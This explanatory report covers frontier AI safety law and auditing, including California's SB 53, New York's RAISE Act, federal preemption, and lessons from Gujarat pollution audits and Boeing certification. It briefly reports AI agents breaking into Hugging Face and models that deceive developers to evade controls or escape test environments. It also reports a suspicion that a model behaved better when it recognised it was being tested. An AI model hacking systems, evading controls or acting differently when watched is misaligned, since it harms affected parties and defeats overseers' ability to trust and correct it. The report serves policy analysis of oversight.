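Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework for "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition is limited to incidents in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the company must describe how it sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. The law does not set the thresholds or define adequate safeguards. A company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

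A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators could obtain it later.

SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. European law might not require such summaries before a model is released. But under the statute in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the office has no right to the underlying tests, and the public cannot obtain the summary through the state's public records law.

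Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk meets the law's high threshold.

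No deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses were reported after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. That part excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether the exclusion applies to a hacking test.

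The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

### How the audits disappeared

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, found that state bills after the veto focused more on transparency and less on legal liability.

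A 2025 draft of SB 53 restored the audits, but only from 2030, and legislators removed them that September, shortly before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law. Under the final version, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but nobody has to check whether it follows its framework. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

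New York also dropped its audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version contains neither the audits required in the bill as first introduced nor whistleblower protections.

There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Tests written into law today might be useless in two years. But an audit of a company's own framework would avoid this problem, because the auditor would check the company against its current promises. Illinois has taken this approach with a law, also starting in 2027, that requires developers to have an independent auditor review whether they are following their own policies, according to an Associated Press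 report in Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

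| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
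| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Required, with major owners named; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No |
| Compulsory audits | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

New York's incident deadline is shorter and better designed. The 72 hours begin once a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not formally concluded that one has. A company with the evidence in its logs therefore could not delay the deadline by putting off a decision about what the logs show. It could still fail to notice the incident, as OpenAI did for at least a week in July.

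The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Companies pay fees to cover its costs, and it can add reporting requirements without new legislation. The version of the act published by the New York State Senate mentions "post-critical safety incident information" as something the office might demand. However, the act does not expressly allow DIGIT to test a model or search a company's records.

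DIGIT is still very small. It appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, with more due to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by evaluating advanced AI systems and reviewing companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the centre's backing at $55 million.

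In November, New York opened its registration portal and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York City department that enforces the hiring software law had no comparable resources when that law took effect.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress and the White House have repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

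The order did not itself repeal any state law. The Justice Department and xAI sued over a Colorado AI law, but the state replaced it with a narrower one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A federal statute would be a more serious threat. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

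The states' position improved in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, proposed turning its ban into a minimum standard that would leave stricter state laws in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

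The industry's main complaint is that companies must follow different rules in each state. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, called for one consistent national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a federal proposal that would block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

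California and New York have already dealt with part of Schruers's complaint by letting officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. Congress has not yet passed one. In early December 2026, SB 53 remained in force, and New York was still telling companies to register by 1 January.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

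The Midas Project could build its case from public documents. In its framework, OpenAI had promised special safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Sam Altman had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level. The group compared the promise with what OpenAI had disclosed about the release and concluded that the safeguards appeared to be missing.

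OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had written in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the model had not shown such autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

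The framework is public, so anyone can judge the argument about its wording. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode had sponsored SB 53, so it was not neutral. But OpenAI's position is also awkward, because it published its clarification of the rule with the model that the rule was supposed to govern.

Outsiders have much less evidence about the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on tests that it considered reasonable substitutes and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To settle the question, an investigator would need the full test results and the advisory group's reasons for accepting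 them, but SB 53 gives the public no right to either.

The attorney general could pursue that evidence. The office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The public therefore could not tell whether state lawyers had examined the evidence and accepted OpenAI's explanation, or had never examined it. When California sued OpenAI in November over later incidents, it relied on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

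The dispute also exposes a bad incentive for lawyers to make the next framework vaguer. A company that promises to run a particular test before every release can be caught skipping it, but a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is very hard to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it.

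New York's wording may help a little. California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to define how much detail is enough.

### Employees as a source of evidence

An employee could have seen the evidence that the Midas Project lacked. Insiders know which tests a company ran, who objected and whether a published summary left out the worst result. But a company can use contracts to discourage them from speaking.

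In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later told The New York Times about the test of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign. After a public outcry, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, and OpenAI released former staff from the restrictions.

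SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these "covered employees" have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53, the company may not use contracts or policies to stop them from reporting it, or retaliate against them if they do. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

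An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its directors every quarter. OpenAI's former directors, who heard in a hallway about the missing approval for the Indian test, might have learned of it through such a channel.

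LawAI considers the right to report breaches of SB 53 the law's most useful addition. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's published risk summary omitted a failed test. A materially misleading summary breaks the law, so she can report it to the attorney general without showing that the model could kill anyone. California's general whistleblower law protects her even if safety is not part of her job.

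Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. If an engineer believes a model could contribute to 40 deaths in one incident, the danger falls below SB 53's threshold of more than 50. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count either, however large. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because nobody can estimate the harm from a new kind of AI risk so precisely.

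The protections also generally exclude people who might have evidence, such as outside evaluators and the contractors who often carry out safety tests. SB 53 does not list evaluators, journalists or the public among those an employee can safely tell. An employee in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October would therefore probably get little protection from SB 53 for talking to METR.

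New York left whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, but its general employment law provides some. LawAI notes that New York already protects contractors and covers reports of serious danger to even one person. In these respects, an engineer may be better protected in New York than in California.

A report may still lead to no action, because California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year, which should at least show whether people are using the system.

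### What a fine can deter

A company deciding whether to break a rule can compare its gain with the expected cost of getting caught, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that the state detects and proves the breach. The fine deters only breaches that would gain the company less than that. If the probability is 10%, a $1 million fine deters breaches worth less than $100,000 to the company.

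These penalties are very small for the largest developers. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes. Employers who retaliate against a whistleblower in California face a state fine of up to $10,000, or about five seconds of Anthropic's revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages.

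Suppose a company of this size could release a model one week earlier by skipping a test it had promised to run, and the model would raise the company's revenue by 1%. The extra week would bring in about $13 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least $130 million to remove the incentive.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Expected cost at a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
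| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a repeat violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | $9 million |
| European Union, 3% of annual turnover of $68 billion | About $2 billion | About $200 million |

Only the European fine would deter the company in this example. The table assumes a full year at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, but the European ceiling depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it would be lower for a fast-growing company. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum.

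RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that New York lawmakers proposed in November, would replace single fines with daily ones and require annual outside audits, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Daily fines would give companies a reason to end a breach quickly. The audits might matter just as much, because they would raise the chance of detection. If that chance rose from 10% to 50%, the $90 million fine would have an expected cost of $45 million, more than three times the gain from skipping the test. Better protection for whistleblowers would also raise the chance of detection.

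The formula leaves out other reasons for a company to obey the law. A company that broke it would have to pay lawyers and might have to hand over embarrassing documents. Customers could move to a competitor, safety researchers could resign, and investors could sue over false statements about risk. The RAISE Act creates no new right for private citizens to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary lawsuit and cite the company's broken promise.

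Most of these consequences depend on someone discovering the violation. Discovery is fairly likely when a public model harms its users, but much less likely when a company breaks a promise about a model it uses only internally, because the state receives a confidential summary written by the company.

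## Who picks and pays the auditor in pollution control and aviation

Compulsory audits make regulators more likely to learn of violations, but only if auditors report what they find. Proposals for AI audits often let a company choose and pay its own auditor, or let the company's staff do some of the checking on a regulator's behalf. Factories in India have worked under the first arrangement for decades, and aircraft makers in the United States have worked under the second.

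### How auditors in Gujarat reported pollution

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a certified private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution control board. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could revoke an auditor's certificate for filing false reports.

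*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

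### Random assignment and repeat measurements

Working with the pollution control board, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new audit system. This group had 233 plants, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things.

| | Old system | New system | Why this change might fail alone |
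|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random | If the fee did not cover the work, auditors would still skip measurements |
| Fee | The plant negotiated it | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Auditors could keep the extra money and still skip measurements |
| Repeat measurements | None | Colleges rechecked 20% of readings, without warning | A reputation for leniency would still win auditors more work |
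| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit | It needs repeat measurements to compare with |

To set the accuracy payments, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. For sulphur dioxide the standard deviation was 108 parts per million, so an auditor who reported 40 when the college found 94 was wrong by half a standard deviation. The researchers then averaged these errors across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

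The new system cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to roughly 5%, but it did not end the cheating. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Pollution was also lower at the plants in the new system than at the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

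The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

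Plants were also no more likely to file an audit under the new system. About 30% of the plants in it still filed nothing each year, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them. Many New York employers give the same explanation for not auditing their hiring software. Better incentives for auditors cannot help when a company avoids the audit.

### Which change mattered

The Gujarat experiment provides strong evidence for the four changes as a package, but it had too few plants to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It does not prove that paying auditors from a central fund makes them honest, because the plants with centrally paid auditors also had random assignment and surprise checks.

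By the second year, 15 audit firms were working under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain it either, because a firm with more money could have done better work at all its plants.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the payments began. But the researchers introduced the payments for all the auditors in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the rise.

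The money in the central fund was raised for the study, so it is unclear who would pay for a permanent fund. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warned that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

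### Repeating a test of an AI model

A regulator could recheck some AI tests more easily than a pollution reading, because smoke disperses, while a company can keep the exact version of the model that an evaluator tested, along with the test and the logs. A second team could rerun the test and check whether the first team reported its results honestly.

But a close match between two teams' results would prove less than it did in Gujarat, where the colleges and the auditors used the same standard procedures to measure pollutants with legal limits. AI evaluators have not agreed on a standard way to measure, for example, a model's ability to deceive its developer. Two teams that ran the same weak test could get the same result and both miss the danger.

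Test results also vary by chance. In the invented case at the start of this reference, a model broke into a network in 7 of 20 attempts. A second set of 20 could easily produce 5 successes or 9, even if both sets were run correctly. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore reward luck unless the tests included many more attempts. Accuracy pay would be even harder to apply to an overall judgement such as "the risk is low", because there is no second measurement to check it against.

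Surprise checks could also be useful in AI. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it, as METR suspected of Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator could compare test results with logs of the model's ordinary work, which would be harder for the company or the model to prepare for.

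Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. Frontier AI has only a few qualified evaluators, and they specialise, so it would make no sense to choose at random between a group that studies biological weapons and one that studies models' reasoning. A regulator could still choose the evaluator itself, as the European Commission can when it appoints outside experts. The regulator could also keep the same evaluator for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to understand a client's accounts, and frontier AI companies are at least as complicated.

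For an unpaid evaluator such as METR, who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. A company that dislikes METR's findings can't cut its pay, but it can decline to invite METR back. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, which would do more for METR's independence than changing who pays.

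### Employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets safety standards before airlines can use it. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces the practice of letting private individuals do some of this work back to the 1920s. Under a programme it adopted in 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of its own employees who make certification decisions on the agency's behalf. The FAA considers these employees legally independent of the manufacturer when they do this work, but the manufacturer still pays and supervises them.

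The arrangement has advantages. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else, and leaving routine approvals to them frees the FAA's staff to examine new or critical systems. Commercial flying in the United States was also very safe in the years after the programme began, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

But the FAA had previously appointed individual engineers as the company's representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Boeing selected and managed about 1,500 representatives. Its managers stood between them and the FAA's technical experts, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. The FAA office that oversaw the representatives had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

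### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames design errors, a lack of openness at Boeing and poor oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican committee members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an international team of aviation authorities, commissioned by the FAA, reached similar conclusions about the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing.

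In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents about MCAS that the agency had planned to review. The international team thought that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of the software.

Some of Boeing's representatives knew important facts that never reached the agency:

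- In 2013, one approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had feared that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". This cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react.
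- In 2016, one asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and decided there was "No real requirement violation".
- In 2017, one knew that a warning about disagreement between sensors did not work on most of the new aircraft, and that Boeing was still delivering them.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the representatives often had no specific duty to pass such concerns on to the FAA. A representative could therefore follow the rules without telling the agency about a serious doubt.

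In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme knew of the survey but told congressional staff that they didn't consider pressure a significant problem. A 2015 settlement with the FAA had already barred the two people in charge of Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company.

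The FAA received poor information, but its managers also sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. More direct reporting by Boeing's representatives would not have solved that second problem.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept the delegation system but took back some control over it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject every representative whom a manufacturer nominates. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* forbids the agency to hand this decision back to the company. It also prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from harassing or threatening representatives, or giving them other duties that conflict with their certification work.

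Makers of large aircraft must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including software that compensates for poor handling, and update the agency as they learn more. They can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to do so, the same maximum as in California's AI law. Before the FAA delegates certain safety decisions to a company, it must also review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

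One weakness is that a representative must report interference to an office of the manufacturer, which investigates and then informs the FAA, so a company could shape the account before the regulator sees it. The law also requires the FAA to assign its own safety advisers to the certification units of large manufacturers. Elias describes regular FAA audits of each unit, but they are required only once every seven years.

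An AI regulator could use a similar system, since a company's safety researchers know its models best. The regulator would need to let them report doubts to it directly, even about things that break no rule. OpenAI's staff misjudged warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, much as Boeing had dismissed the concern about MCAS.

But AI has less work that would be safe to delegate to companies. The FAA meant to give manufacturers the well-understood, low-risk approvals and keep the new and critical ones. AI company staff could perhaps certify that only authorised employees can access a model's weights. Judging whether a new model might escape its test environment, however, is the kind of decision the FAA was supposed to keep.

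### Inspectors of auditors and resident inspectors

Another approach lets companies keep choosing their auditors but puts the auditors under inspection. Congress adopted it for accounting in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed even though its accounts had been audited. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

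This board makes careless audits riskier for the auditor, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. But the company still hires and pays its auditor, so the original conflict of interest remains. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform, including this one, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Their experiment combined checks with random assignment of auditors, so it isn't direct evidence that inspection alone works.

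An inspector of AI auditors would also need standards to judge them by. Accountants have detailed standards for what a company must report and how an auditor should check it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards would need the government's final approval. Until those standards exist, the inspector could check for conflicts of interest and missing evidence, but would have trouble proving that an evaluator had chosen the wrong test.

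Regulators can also put their own people inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank supervisors work inside the largest American banks. Their effect is hard to isolate because there are no nuclear plants without resident inspectors to compare against, and the most heavily supervised banks are also the largest and most complicated. Supervisors were already working inside big banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

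Inspectors who spend years with one company may also come to share its priorities. In 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency's office dedicated to overseeing Boeing was focused on meeting the company's certification needs and gave few resources to oversight. To limit such loyalties, the 2020 law bars FAA employees from supervising the oversight of a manufacturer they worked for in the previous year, and stops the agency from paying bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. METR's staff inside Anthropic could develop the same loyalties. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

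## The White House accord and the proposals for licensed auditors

On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to check their own AI models and to let outsiders test whether the checks work. Their leaders signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU's code of practice, are not among the six companies.

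The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is "morally binding" and creates no new regulatory requirements.

### Four layers

In the White House accord, each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

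| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| An internal team | To have staff confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any faults |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the same controls work |
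| A board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed |

The first layer covers training, unlike most AI laws. The promise about hacking addresses the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. An auditor hired in December could therefore start work a month before there are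 any standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define who qualifies as an "auditor or evaluator". A company could hire METR, an accounting firm or a security consultancy, and each would look for different things. The company also chooses the auditor, presumably pays it, and can decide how much to show it.

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company designed a monitor to read one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions, and the monitor did so, the control would be operating as intended even though it missed 99% of sessions. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a single testing method or establish a common auditor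 appointed by the government.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company has not promised to publish anything. The committee is supposed to make sure staff fix any faults, but the accord provides no penalty if they don't. Consumer protection law might apply if someone discovered that a company had publicly claimed to pass an audit it had failed.

### The case for self-policing

Trump praised the companies for this approach. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Zuckerberg called it significant that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, and said this should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

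One practical reason to start this way is that the companies can hire auditors within weeks, whereas Congress has been working on an audit bill for months without passing it. Nobody yet knows which standards would work best, and six companies trying different auditors might find out. The accord also allows for later legislation, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

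Critics reply that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its safety framework, cited Anthropic as an example. The company's latest framework dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place", which suggests that a company could sign the accord and still prioritize staying ahead of its competitors.

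Amodei answered Calvin in a long reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted. He defended the change to the framework as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

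Amodei's example is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large loss for safety. But the accord covers six companies, and the public needs the most protection from whichever is least willing to accept such a loss. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to review the most advanced models. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuseonx, reports that he has said third-party audits alone are not enough.

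### Checking a company against its own rules

The third layer could be more useful if the auditor had an existing written standard to check against. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company is following its published safety framework. The reviewer would not need to decide how much risk is acceptable or which tests are best, because the company has already made those choices in public.

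Homewood and colleagues expect the reviews to have two main benefits. Staff are more likely to follow a rule if they know that someone will check, and the results can reassure people who cannot observe the company's work directly, including its own directors. The reviews also take up money and staff time, give another organisation access to sensitive information, and can damage the company's reputation if the result is bad. Methods from other industries could reduce these problems but probably not eliminate them.

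A company would have to decide who does the review, what information they can use, how they judge compliance, what they publish, when the review takes place and how its results affect decisions about models. Homewood and colleagues give minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to each question. In a modest version, a reviewer might read documents once a year and write a private report. A more demanding review could add staff interviews and system logs, take place before important decisions, and end with a public verdict. The modest review is cheaper and easier to arrange now, but a company could hide a breach by leaving it out of the documents.

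Such a reviewer could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which outsiders could not see OpenAI's evidence about how autonomous the model was. The reviewer would still have had to interpret a framework that OpenAI itself called ambiguous. The reviewer also cannot fault a company for keeping a weak promise, so review works best when the law sets minimum requirements for the framework or someone else judges whether the framework is good enough.

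### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would apply to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and would give the biggest companies more duties.

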